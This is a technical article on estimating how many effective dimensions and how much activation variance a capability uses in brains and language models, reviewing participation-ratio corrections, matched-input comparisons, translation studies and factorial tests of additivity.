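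Cross-validated PCA uses such repeats to measure how much variance the images cause along each direction. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix and ranks them by their eigenvalues. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes splitting the repeats into two halves, running PCA on one half, projecting both halves onto the resulting directions and computing the covariance between the two sets of projections. Noise should not covary across the halves, so any covariance comes from the images.

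The neuroscientists who introduced the method applied it to seven recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which saw about 2,800 natural images twice each. The variance along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n. They interpreted this as a compromise between efficiency, which favours equal variance in all directions, and smoothness, which requires similar images to produce similar responses. According to their theory, the responses would not be smooth if the variance declined more slowly than 1/n.

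Such a spectrum has no fixed number of effective dimensions. If the variances follow 1/n exactly, the participation ratio is about 44 for 2,800 directions and 58 for 10,000, and it keeps growing as researchers measure more directions.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that cross-validated PCA is biased because it finds its directions from noisy responses, and the noise tilts them. Suppose that topic in the toy network has the direction (1, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.6), so that it is no longer at right angles to language. The largest eigenvector of the ordinary covariance matrix then lies close to the topic direction, and cross-validated PCA assigns 0.41 of language's variance to that eigenvector and 0.59 to the other. The participation ratio is 1.9, although language uses only one direction. The eigenvalues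 of the cross-covariance are still 1 and 0, which correctly give one dimension, so the procedure above takes its eigenvectors from the cross-covariance.

The problem was serious enough to affect the mouse results. Pospisil and Pillow simulated data that resembled the seven recordings but had a known rate of decline. Cross-validated PCA consistently underestimated this rate, and the error was larger when the directions of the noise were unrelated to those of the signal. Their own method first estimates the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on, and then fits a spectrum to these averages. In the simulations, it recovered the true rate of decline.

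When they applied it to the real recordings, the variance declined slowly across the leading directions and faster across the rest, where the decline was about 20% steeper than 1/n. They estimated that the first ten directions account for about 30% of the variation. An exact 1/n law with 10,000 directions would give the same share, so the evidence against the original account is the steeper decline among the later directions. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation has substantially fewer dimensions than earlier work suggested.

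Gauthaman and colleagues, by contrast, detected image-related variance in the human brain along directions whose ranks spanned almost four orders of magnitude. They argue that dropping any of the weaker directions would lose information about the images. In their view, estimates of effective dimensionality in visual cortex probably reflect the number of images or recording channels rather than a property of the brain.

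Yet in one participant, whose results closely matched the others', the variances fell roughly as 1/n^1.6. Under an exact law of that form, the participation ratio never exceeds about 4.5, no matter how many directions we include. Thousands of detectable directions are therefore compatible with a participation ratio in single digits. (The exponent depends on the estimation method, so 4.5 is only an illustration, and the human and mouse exponents are not directly comparable.)

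### Correcting for small samples

Participation ratios computed from small samples are too low. For centred activations of equal length, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between two independently drawn activations. If the ratio is 100, two unrelated activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in size. The standard calculation compares each of P inputs with all P inputs, including itself. These self-comparisons make up 1/P of the total and always have a squared cosine of 1, so they add about 1/P to the average, which lowers the participation ratio.

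Chun and colleagues derived a more general approximation for P inputs and Q recorded neurons:

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value)

It assumes that the activations are centred, that their lengths are uniform, that the same holds for the neurons, and that P, Q and the true value are all large. If the true value is 50 and there are 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the naive estimate would be about 29.

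Their corrected estimator leaves out every term in which the same input or the same neuron occurs twice. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, it stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. It had a very small bias with very few inputs or neurons, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased. The team also tested it on recordings from mice, macaques and humans. Nobody knows the true values for these recordings, so they compared how much the estimates changed when they used only part of the data. The corrected estimate changed least.

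They then applied it to a Llama 3 model with a width of 4,096, using the activation on the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They calculated the participation ratio separately for each language, so in the running example's terms they measured everything except language. With only a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was substantially too low at every layer. It still showed the dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it hid smaller differences between layers. They only needed to correct for the number of inputs, because researchers can observe every coordinate of a language model's activations.

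Cross-covariances need a correction too, because the unshared parts of the activations add noise to every entry of the matrix. If the activations in the width-100 example are Gaussian, the uncorrected participation ratio of the capability is about 6.3 with 100 pairs and 9.4 with 1,000, instead of the true value of 10.

Comparing different pairs with each other solves this problem. Number the pairs and let i and j be any two different ones. Then

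(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ≈ average of (x_i · x′_i)(x_j · x′_j)

λ₁² + λ₂² + … ≈ average of (x_i · x_j)(x′_i · x′_j)

and the participation ratio is approximately the upper average divided by the lower one. The lower average multiplies a comparison between two first members by a comparison between the corresponding second members. The unshared parts of the first members are independent of those of the second members, so they average out even if they are strongly correlated across coordinates.

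This matters because the unshared part of a language model's activation includes topic, style and much else that affects many coordinates at once. Chun and colleagues also offer a noise correction that uses two recordings of each input, which they extend to more than two for correlated noise. Pospisil and Pillow proved that their estimates of the eigenvalues' powers are unbiased for any noise covariance. Chun and colleagues object that this earlier correction requires strong distributional assumptions, but Pospisil and Pillow state that their proof requires only finite moments.

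### How the prompts affect the count

Even a perfectly estimated participation ratio depends on the inputs. Suppose a model represents eleven languages with average activations that are all equally far apart. If the languages are equally common in the collection, the participation ratio of the shared part is 10. If 90% of the texts are in English and 1% are in each of the other languages, it is 3.3, although the model is the same.

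*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) shows how strong such effects can be. The study covers 18 language models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation with a learned vector for each token. Guda took the activation at the end of each prompt, removed its component along the predicted token's vector, and measured the participation ratio of the leading directions in what was left.

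On questions with one-word answers, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4, the participation ratio averaged about 4 in the ten models trained to follow instructions. In the eight base models, which lack that training, it ranged from 2.9 to 7.2. Neither group showed a significant correlation with width. When the instruction-trained models continued the opening of a story, the ratio averaged 13.6 and ranged from 5.9 to 23.4, again with no correlation with width. It was 10.7 for Llama 70B and 9.3 for Llama 8B, which is half as wide.

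The single-digit figures don't mean that the models used fewer than ten directions. After removing the leading directions, Guda found a participation ratio of about 10 in the next group and between 33 and 65 in the remainder. With the leading directions included, the overall participation ratio was only about 4, because they have so much more variance than the others. As in the width-100 example, the participation ratios of the parts don't add up to that of the whole, but the gap here is much larger.

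The design of the prompts helps explain why the leading count was so low. The 224 short-answer prompts came from 14 questions, each worded in 16 ways by combining four two-way choices. If the effects of the questions and wording choices simply added, the questions could account for at most 13 directions and the four wording choices for one each, giving at most 17 in a model of any width. The participation ratio of the weak remainder exceeds 17, which suggests that questions and wordings interact, but the number of leading directions is well below 17.

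Guda attributes the low counts partly to the way models choose the next token, which works the same in models of every width. But the participation ratio more than tripled from one set of prompts to the other, even though that mechanism was the same for both. Guda concludes that the demands of the prompts, not the capacity of the model, determine the participation ratio. If a capability has a participation ratio of 4 on such prompts in a model 8,192 wide, the other 8,188 dimensions are not necessarily free, because activations on other prompts could vary along many of them.

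The participation ratio also depends on the model. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small transformers, all 768 wide, on the same text. Some were trained to hold the information in every layer in a form that the model could read out directly as a prediction. In the layers that do most of the intermediate computation, their participation ratio was about 14, compared with about 25 in ordinary models. They still matched ordinary models at predicting text and on tests of grammar and of guessing the last word of a passage. Other models had a fixed rotation of the residual stream partway through the network. Those that trained successfully had about twice the usual participation ratio in the same layers, again with no change in quality. Models with similar abilities can therefore differ several-fold in how many effective dimensions they use, so a high participation ratio is weak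 evidence that a capability needs that many.

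## What matched inputs have shown in trained language models

The studies in this section compared activations on matched inputs to find out, for example, which layers handle distant context or whether a model represents translations of the same text similarly. They weren't designed to measure capacity, but we can often convert their similarity scores into variance shares. The conversion depends on how the researchers built the pairs and whether they subtracted the mean.

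### The same token with less context

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the early layers of language models specialise in recent tokens. Using passages from the Pile, a large text collection, it recorded the residual stream at the same token with all the preceding text and again with only the last five or ten tokens. It then subtracted the mean over all tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the two activations at each layer.

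With five tokens of context, the median similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly levelled off, apart from a rise in the final layer. Even ten tokens usually did not bring it close to 1. So early layers mostly use nearby text, but not exclusively. Cutting the prompt to the current token alone made the similarity much lower than with five tokens, even just after the first layer. This rules out the explanation that early activations consist mainly of the current token's own vector, which truncation cannot change.

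A cosine similarity of 0.6 would imply a share of 36%, by the squaring rule, if truncation only removes the earlier context, and 60% if something unrelated replaces it. The true share is probably in between. Layers use attention to combine information from earlier tokens, giving each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the earlier text is removed, its weight goes to the remaining tokens, so their contributions change too. The token is also now near the start of the prompt, where models sometimes behave differently.

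The median does not show a long tail of tokens with negative similarity, which no share of variance can explain. The team suspects that truncation has turned some of them from ordinary full stops or line breaks into the resting positions described earlier. Subtracting the mean can then make the similarity negative. Suppose resting positions have a length of 100 in one direction and make up 1% of tokens. The mean includes 1 unit in that direction, so subtracting it puts an ordinary full stop at −1 and a resting one at +99. If the ordinary full stop also has a component of length 3 in other directions, the cosine similarity between the two is about −0.3.

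Such tokens also make the median cosine a poor substitute for the ratio in the variance-share formula. The ratio averages dot products, so long vectors count the most, while the median cosine describes a typical token.

With ten tokens of context, the similarity just after the first layer was extremely high for words and word fragments, notably lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and substantially lower for punctuation. The team guesses that a model has to assemble fragments into words before it can do much else with them, but can start using distant context immediately at a comma or a full stop. For instance, a model sometimes stores a summary of a clause's sentiment at a comma.

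The team attributes the rise in the final layer to the model deleting distant context that it had kept for use at later tokens. But the share due to recent tokens could also rise if the last layer adds a large component that depends on nearby words, even if the model deletes nothing.

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the distant text instead of deleting it, which keeps the token being measured at the same position. They tested six models of about 0.5 billion parameters that they had trained themselves, and four Llama models. On passages from books, shuffling distant text had little effect on the activations of the Llama 3.1 models. The similarity between activations on the original and shuffled passages dropped sharply only when the shuffling reached nearby text. Shuffled text contains the same words, so its language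 and much of its topic are still recognisable. The result therefore shows that the order of distant words matters little, but the language or topic of the distant text could still account for a large share of the variance.

### Correcting for similarity between unrelated inputs

Sun and Hsieh did not subtract the mean activation. They instead subtracted the average cosine similarity between unrelated tokens from that between matched ones. This is a common correction, but it does not give a variance share. If the activations are all about equally long, a is the average cosine similarity of random pairs and c is that of matched pairs, then

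share = (c − a) / (1 − a)

If random pairs have a similarity of a = 0.3 and matched pairs 0.65, the difference is 0.35 and the share is 0.35 / (1 − 0.3) = 50%. If random pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and matched pairs 0.95, the difference is only 0.05, but the share is still 50%. Without the division by 1 − a, matched inputs will seem to have little in common in a layer where all activations look alike.

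This affects some of Sun and Hsieh's results. They found that the corrected similarity falls with depth and concluded that distant context has more influence in later layers. But on synthetic sequences, unrelated activations in the deeper layers of one of their models were extremely similar, so the difference had to be small regardless of how the model used the context.

The correction comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which compared the activations of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. The paper tested three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, on words that occurred in at least five contexts. In all three, the corrected similarity between occurrences of the same word fell with depth. Words such as "the",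 "of" and "to" had some of the lowest similarities, which fits DeepMind's later finding that the activations of common words incorporate context early.

Ethayarajh also concluded that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific, because the corrected similarity there was close to zero. This is very weak evidence, because the correction subtracts the cosine similarity between two random words, which was almost perfect in that layer. If that similarity was 0.99, the corrected value could not have exceeded 0.01 even if the model had ignored context completely.

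In the paper's best-known result, Ethayarajh reports that a static vector, meaning one fixed vector per word, can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations on average, in every layer of all three models. This figure should not be read as the share of variance due to the word, because ELMo's input layer ignores context and gives a word the same vector every time, so a static vector should explain everything there. The calculation probably subtracted each word's own mean first, which would remove what the word's occurrences have in common. The 5% would then describe only how the remaining variation is spread over directions.

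High similarity between unrelated inputs also occurs in newer models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the distance between each word type's average activation and the overall mean. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, this distance is about 0.6 to 0.7 times the length of the mean itself. Two words' average activations would then have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 before centring, even if they had nothing in common apart from the mean.

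### How much variance the current and next tokens explain

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) uses group averages instead of pairs to measure how much of the variance in activations is due to the next token in the text. It groups activations near the output of several language models by next token, using every token that occurs at least 50 times. The next token accounted for about 9% to 21% of the variance, except in GPT-2 XL, where it accounted for about 31%. Part of this came from differences between broad categories of token (4.3% to 12%, and 28% in GPT-2 XL), and the rest from differences between tokens in the same category.

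These shares are low, given that the next token is what a language model learns to predict. One reason is that the actual next token is often unpredictable, so the model cannot represent it in advance. Another is that the activation also has to carry information that the model uses at later tokens.

The share of variance explained can be much higher on narrower inputs. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that, in three experiments where transformers had to infer a task from context, the task and the current token together explained most of the variance once the context was long. Ordinary text varies in many more ways than the inputs in those experiments.

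The current token also illustrates why the independence assumption matters. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into the token's original vector, with a length of about 3.1, and everything that the layers have added. The added part grows from a length of 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, and its cosine similarity with the token's vector is about −0.35. If that figure holds at layer 23, the added part includes about −3.4 units along the token's vector, which is enough to cancel it. Two occurrences of a word could then have little of the original vector left in common, and any similarity between them would come mainly from what later layers had written about the word. (These lengths are apparently not centred, so part of the cancellation may involve the mean.)

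### Translations

Translations are natural matched inputs because they share a meaning and differ in language, but some of the evidence on how models represent languages does not use them. For *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) ran ordinary web text in 88 languages through XLM-R, a model that predicts missing words. They found the mean activation for each language and the directions in which its activations varied most. Covering most of the variance in a language's activations typically took 335 of the 768 dimensions.

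Chang and colleagues found that languages used similar directions once each language's mean activation was subtracted. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to rotating the activations by less than five degrees and stretching or shrinking them by a factor of less than 1.6. The means had a large effect on the model's output. When the researchers shifted activations from one language's mean to a target language's mean and restricted them to the target language's directions, the proportion of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%.

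This suggests that the language of a text mostly adds a fixed vector to the activations in these layers. But two languages could still use the same directions for different meanings, so showing that translations have similar activations requires comparing each sentence with its translation.

Raw similarities between translations are hard to interpret without knowing how similar random pairs are. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) compared the same facts in English and other languages, and found that their average cosine similarity peaks at around 0.8 in the middle layers of LLaMA2 and BLOOM. Translations would share 75% of the variance if random pairs had a similarity of 0.2, but only 33% if random pairs had a similarity of 0.7. The study also compared the translations with unrelated facts, some of the same kind and some of different kinds, which helps to separate similarity due to the particular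 fact from similarity due to its kind.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) shows that raw similarity can be misleading. The similarity between Finnish sentences and their English translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high and fell sharply after layer 22, but the similarity between Finnish sentences and random English sentences followed the same pattern. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* subtracts the similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations and finds that the difference is largest in the middle layers. This is better evidence that translations share something in those layers, although the difference doesn't measure a share of variance.

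The easiest figures to convert come from Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 models. For each neuron (here, one coordinate of the activation), they correlated its values on the sentences in one language with its values on the translations, then averaged the absolute correlations over neurons, layers and pairs of languages. Correlation subtracts the mean for each language, so this average, without squaring, estimates the share of variance within a language that comes from what translations have in common.

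| Model | Average correlation between translations | Score on tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On this reading, translations share between about a third and two thirds of the variance within a language. The share due to meaning is probably smaller, because taking absolute values counts negative correlations as similarity, and averaging the activations over whole sentences smooths out variation between tokens.

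The figure for OPT suggests a more serious problem, which is that some of the correlation between translations may not come from their meaning. OPT was trained almost entirely on English, and it scored lowest in the table when Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. Its average correlation was still 0.35. Translations tend to share names, numbers, punctuation and relative length, and a model can represent all of these without understanding the sentence. A fair estimate for meaning would need control pairs that match in these respects but have different meanings.

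Input length alone can strongly affect the measured similarity between activations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the activations for each programming language were to those for English. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between this similarity and the average length of the code reached 0.96 in absolute value, even though the researchers had subtracted the mean. Without the check for length, one could easily have concluded that the model represents some programming languages as more English-like than others.

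Punctuation can have a similar effect. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), which compares translations in DeepSeek-V3, leaves out the last two tokens of every sentence because they are consistently punctuation and would make the activations trivially similar.

Two studies control more selectively which property the inputs share. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that share either only grammatical structure or only meaning. Similarity due to grammar was high from the first layers and stayed roughly constant, while similarity due to meaning was concentrated in the inner layers. The estimated contributions of grammar and meaning together accounted for only a fraction of the information in the activations.

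*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compares topic vectors (directions that represent a topic) derived separately from text in different languages. In four models with between 27 billion and 141 billion parameters, vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If each vector is the sum of a common part and an independent language-specific part, with the same relative sizes in each language, about 80% of its squared length is common to both languages. The similarity does not measure how much of the whole activation the topic takes up.

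### Small shares that are easy to read

Holmström and colleagues also found an extreme case of uneven variance. In the layers of Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B where their measures of sharing peaked, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance across tokens. A classifier given only these two directions identified the language no better than chance, while one given everything else was 96% to 99% accurate.

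Language identity therefore probably accounts for at most about 2% of the variance in these layers, even though it can be read from them almost perfectly. Nearly every other capability would also have a tiny share, unless it used one of the two dominant directions. The raw variance share is a poor measure of capacity in such layers. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may help, but only if the dominant directions line up with a few coordinates.

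### Information that persists across tokens

Two positions in the same text also form a matched pair, because they usually share a language, topic and style but have different words around them. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) computed the correlation between activations at two positions as a function of the distance between them. They subtracted the mean at each position and divided by the total variance, which gives the correlation used in the variance-share formula.

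If contributions add and are independent, the correlation at a long distance is the combined share of everything that stays the same over that distance. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of any single persistent factor, such as language, provided the model represents that factor in the same direction at both positions. If the direction changes along the text, the correlation misses the factor. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest using the full cross-covariance matrix to find out how often this happens.

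The researchers applied the measure to five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia families. In all of them, the correlation summed over distances grew with depth, roughly tracking how long sparse-autoencoder features stayed active. Part of this growth remained when the researchers shuffled the positions, so it reflects differences between whole texts rather than the order of words within them. When they subtracted each text's mean to remove this part, the sum levelled off in the second half of the network. That correction is reasonable for studying how information changes along a text, but it would remove most of what a model represents about which language the text is in, since that seldom changes within a text.

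Cagnetta and Acevedo then removed features from the earlier positions and measured how much the correlation with a later position fell. They used long stretches of text over which one feature stayed active, and the deepest layer with an available sparse autoencoder. The ranges below cover two text collections.

| Model | One persistent feature removed | Three removed | All active features removed |
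|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3–4% | 6–8% | 59–68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 5–6% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 4–6% | 64–68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 10–20% | 66–68% |
| Pythia-160M | 12–13% | 18–24% | 44–60% |

Removing an active feature that did not persist reduced the correlation by less than 1%. So persistent features do contribute to it, but no single one dominates. The table gives percentages of the correlation, not of the total variance. If the correlation were 0.3, removing 4% of it would correspond to about 1% of the variance. Removing every active feature usually left a third or more of the correlation, so a count of features would miss much of what persists.

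The researchers also trained a small transformer on artificial sequences whose hidden variables they knew. A tree of these variables generated each 32-token sequence, with higher variables affecting longer stretches. In one layer that they analysed in detail, the variables that should persist accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured correlation, depending on the distance. Most of the rest came from parts of the activation that were not a sum of separate contributions. In another layer, a variable that governed eight tokens explained at most about 10% of the variance but was perfectly readable, which confirms that a variable with a small share can still be fully represented.

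### Names in a completion task

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured a variance share for one task without using pairs. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on last-token activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and looked for features much more active when a particular name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

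The most selective feature explained 3.4% of the variance, the top five 11.1%, the top ten 21.2% and all fifteen 30.7%. The whole autoencoder explained 99.7%. Fifteen directions are 2% of the model's 768 dimensions, so the fifteen features' share of the variance is about fifteen times their share of the dimensions.

The 30.7% applies to prompts that all followed the same pattern and varied only in the names (from a pool of 16), their order, the place and the object. In ordinary text, where much more varies, the same features would probably explain far less of the variation. The figure may also understate how much of the variation across these prompts is due to the answer, because features outside the chosen fifteen could respond to it too. Comparing pairs of prompts with the same answer and everything else redrawn would measure this directly, without having to choose features.

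Even a precise share would not measure how much of the representation the model uses. When Munigety removed all fifteen features, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Either it was reading the name from elsewhere in the activation, or much of what the features contained was not needed for the answer.

Activations can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they produced activations similar to those from its training context, but they describe this result as correlational. Prompts that resemble the training context in one respect may resemble it in others, and any of these similarities could trigger the behaviour.

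## Whether contributions add: factorial experiments

Most of these conversions from similarity to variance share assume that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. This is plausible in a transformer because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If one layer adds a vector for French and another adds a vector for cooking, the stream contains their sum.

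But the contributions of factors may not add, even though the outputs of layers do. Each layer computes its output nonlinearly from what is already in the stream, so a single layer can respond to a combination of factors. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for French recipes and 0 otherwise, in a collection where half the texts are French and, independently, half are recipes. Language alone accounts for a third of the variance in its output, topic alone for another third, and their interaction for the rest. When the network adds this output to the stream, it adds the interaction too.

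Interactions can also arise by accident. A commenter on the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests two ways this could happen. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a head that carries information about two features carries less about one when the other is present. Neurons can also saturate. Both effects make the model represent the first feature slightly differently depending on the second.

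Researchers sometimes test for interactions by training a linear classifier to detect whether exactly one of two features is present. If contributions add, the four groups of activations sit at the corners of a parallelogram, and a flat boundary can put three of them on the correct side, so the classifier can reach 75% accuracy without any interaction. One commenter who tried the test on another model got over 90% for each feature separately but at most 75% for detecting exactly one of the two, which is not evidence of an interaction.

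### The two-by-two design

A factorial experiment measures every combination of the factors, and the smallest one needs four inputs: a baseline, one with only the first factor changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed. Writing h for the activation,

effect of A = h(A) − h(baseline)

effect of B = h(B) − h(baseline)

joint effect = h(A and B) − h(baseline)

interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

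If contributions add, the interaction is zero. In the toy network, with an English match report as the baseline, changing the language to French adds (1.2, 1.6) and changing the topic to cooking adds (4.8, −3.6). Changing both adds (6.0, −2.0), the sum of the two separate changes.

A long interaction vector can account for little variance. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance due to the interaction is one sixteenth of the vector's squared length. If the two effects and the interaction also have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the interaction accounts for only 9% of the variance.

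### Personas and tasks

*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) applied this design to prompts that give a language model both a persona and a task, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings as Yoda. The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person" and the baseline task was to give advice on a difficult decision. Xu used a small grid of four personas and three tasks, and a larger one of eight longer persona descriptions and six tasks. The main model was Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model trained to follow instructions.

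Xu ran each combined prompt, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the baseline plus the two separate effects, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. These are the medians for Gemma:

| Layer | 12 combinations, last prompt token | 12 combinations, first generated token | 48 combinations, last prompt token | 48 combinations, first generated token |
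|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.229 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 1.371 | – | 0.518 | 0.157 |

Two Qwen-2.5 models showed a similar pattern, with low divergences in early layers and generally higher ones in later layers. Xu concludes that personas and tasks combine almost additively in the early and middle layers, near the start of the answer.

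The divergences may make the contributions look more additive than they are. After a replacement at layer 6, the later layers can still get the persona and the task from the earlier tokens, which Xu left untouched, so even a poor replacement might produce a low divergence. At layer 18, fewer layers remain to correct the error, so the divergence would tend to rise with depth even if the interaction stayed the same size. Replacing the activation with the plain baseline would help to separate these explanations. If that also produced a low divergence at layer 6, Xu's low divergence there would be weak evidence of additivity.

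Comparing the vectors directly avoids this problem. At layer 14, the median cosine similarity between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.874 at the last prompt token in the small grid, and 0.818 in the large one. At a cosine of 0.874, no multiple of the sum can account for more than 76% of the joint effect's squared length, so the interaction must be at least 49% as long as the joint effect.

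The cosine can also be high because one effect is much larger than the other. Suppose the task effect is twice as long as the persona effect and at right angles to it. If the persona contributed a completely different vector of the same length when combined with the task, the cosine could still be 0.8.

Xu acknowledges that the interaction can be large even where the replacement works well, and suggests that normalisation before the next layer may absorb part of it. A harmless interaction may not matter for predicting what the model will do, but it matters for estimating capacity, because variance shares and dimension counts include everything in the activation, whether or not the model uses it.

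Xu also looked for words typical of each persona in 24 longer answers, such as "redundancy" for a software engineer. At least one appeared in 66.7% of the answers when Xu changed nothing, in 58.3% after the additive replacement at layer 14, and in 4.2% when the prompt had no persona. The similar rates with and without the replacement are weak evidence for additivity, because 62.5% of the answers still contained a typical word when Xu subtracted the persona effect at the same token and layer. Since removing the persona effect barely changed the result, this check can hardly test whether that effect adds to the task's.

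### Capabilities spread over many tokens

The model evidently gets much of its information about the persona from elsewhere. Xu confirmed this by removing the persona text from the prompt and trying to compensate by inserting an activation. With no activation inserted, the median divergence from the model's predictions with the full text was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at the last prompt token in layer 14 reduced the divergence only to 2.84, and inserting it at several layers at once gave between 2.81 and 3.04.

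Even the true activation, copied from a run with the persona text, reduced the divergence only to 2.64, so the additivity assumption is not the main reason for this failure. Xu's explanation is that the model keeps attending to the persona text while it writes, so no single activation can replace that text.

Measuring at a single token position will therefore undercount a capability that is spread over many. A comparison of matched inputs might correctly show that the persona accounts for 2% of the variance at the last token, even though the model stores far more information about the persona at earlier tokens and reads it when needed.

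Measuring at the persona text creates the opposite problem. The persona determines the words there, so nearly all the variance depends on the persona, including the variance that represents the particular wording. A fairer estimate would use several descriptions of each persona and compare pairs that share the persona but not the wording.

Adding up dimensions across tokens can also mislead. If forty tokens represent the persona along the same direction, the sum is forty because the model stores the persona forty times. But the persona uses only one dimension of the stream's width. The sum is the right count for measuring how much of the model's total working memory the persona takes up, but not how much of the width.

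### When the choice of factors creates the interaction

Some interactions are much larger than the one between personas and tasks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) varied whether a statement was true and whether it was negated, and recorded activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B at the end of each statement. Changing a false statement into a true one moved the activation in partly opposite directions for statements with and without a "not" (cosine similarity −0.415). If contributions added, the two effects would be the same.

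A direction that distinguished true from false affirmative statements nearly always ranked true negated statements below false ones. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen false one 98.1% of the time when both were affirmative, but only 7.9% of the time when both were negated.

If the two effects are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 means that truth by itself accounts for 29% of the variance that depends on truth, and its interaction with negation accounts for the other 71%. An estimate from shared-variable pairs that agree in truth but have negation redrawn would include only the 29%.

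But we could describe the same four kinds of statement differently. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" both pair the Sun with the right category, although only the first is true. If the factors are negation and whether the category is right, the 71% becomes the separate contribution of the right category, and the 29% becomes an interaction. The activations are the same in both descriptions, so a large interaction may mean that the network represents a different factor from the one the researcher chose.

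### Position, context and the current token

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) was an early attempt to split activations into additive parts for position and context. It averaged activations over texts to get a position vector for each position, and over positions to get a context vector for each text. It then wrote each activation as the sum of the overall mean, its position vector, its context vector and a remainder.

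In the models tested, the position vectors varied along only about 8 to 13 dimensions. Measured by variation along each set's largest direction, the position vectors were 0.84 times as large as the centred activations in GPT-2 on web text, but only 0.07 to 0.21 times as large in Llama 2. This is probably because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the start, whereas Llama 2 applies position only inside attention. Position and context vectors were almost at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of about 0.05. In Llama 2 it was 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the texts, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors.

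Any table of activations can be split in this way, so only the size of the remainder shows whether position and context add. Song and Zhong call the remainder "not negligible" and leave its interactions to future work. Their design alone cannot isolate these interactions because each text has only one token at each position, so the remainder mixes any interaction between position and context with the effect of the token itself. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits activations more simply into a positional and a semantic vector, which puts any interaction into the semantic vector.

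A later paper by Zhong and other colleagues, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, solves the problem by using many sequences for each combination of task and current token. For small transformers trained from scratch, it reports how much of the variance between these combinations comes from the interaction between task and token.

| What the transformer predicted | Share due to interaction in early layers | Share due to interaction in the last layer measured |
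|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a biased die | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| The next state of a Markov chain | less than 0.1% | 51.2% |
| The output of a linear function | less than 0.1% | 11.7% |

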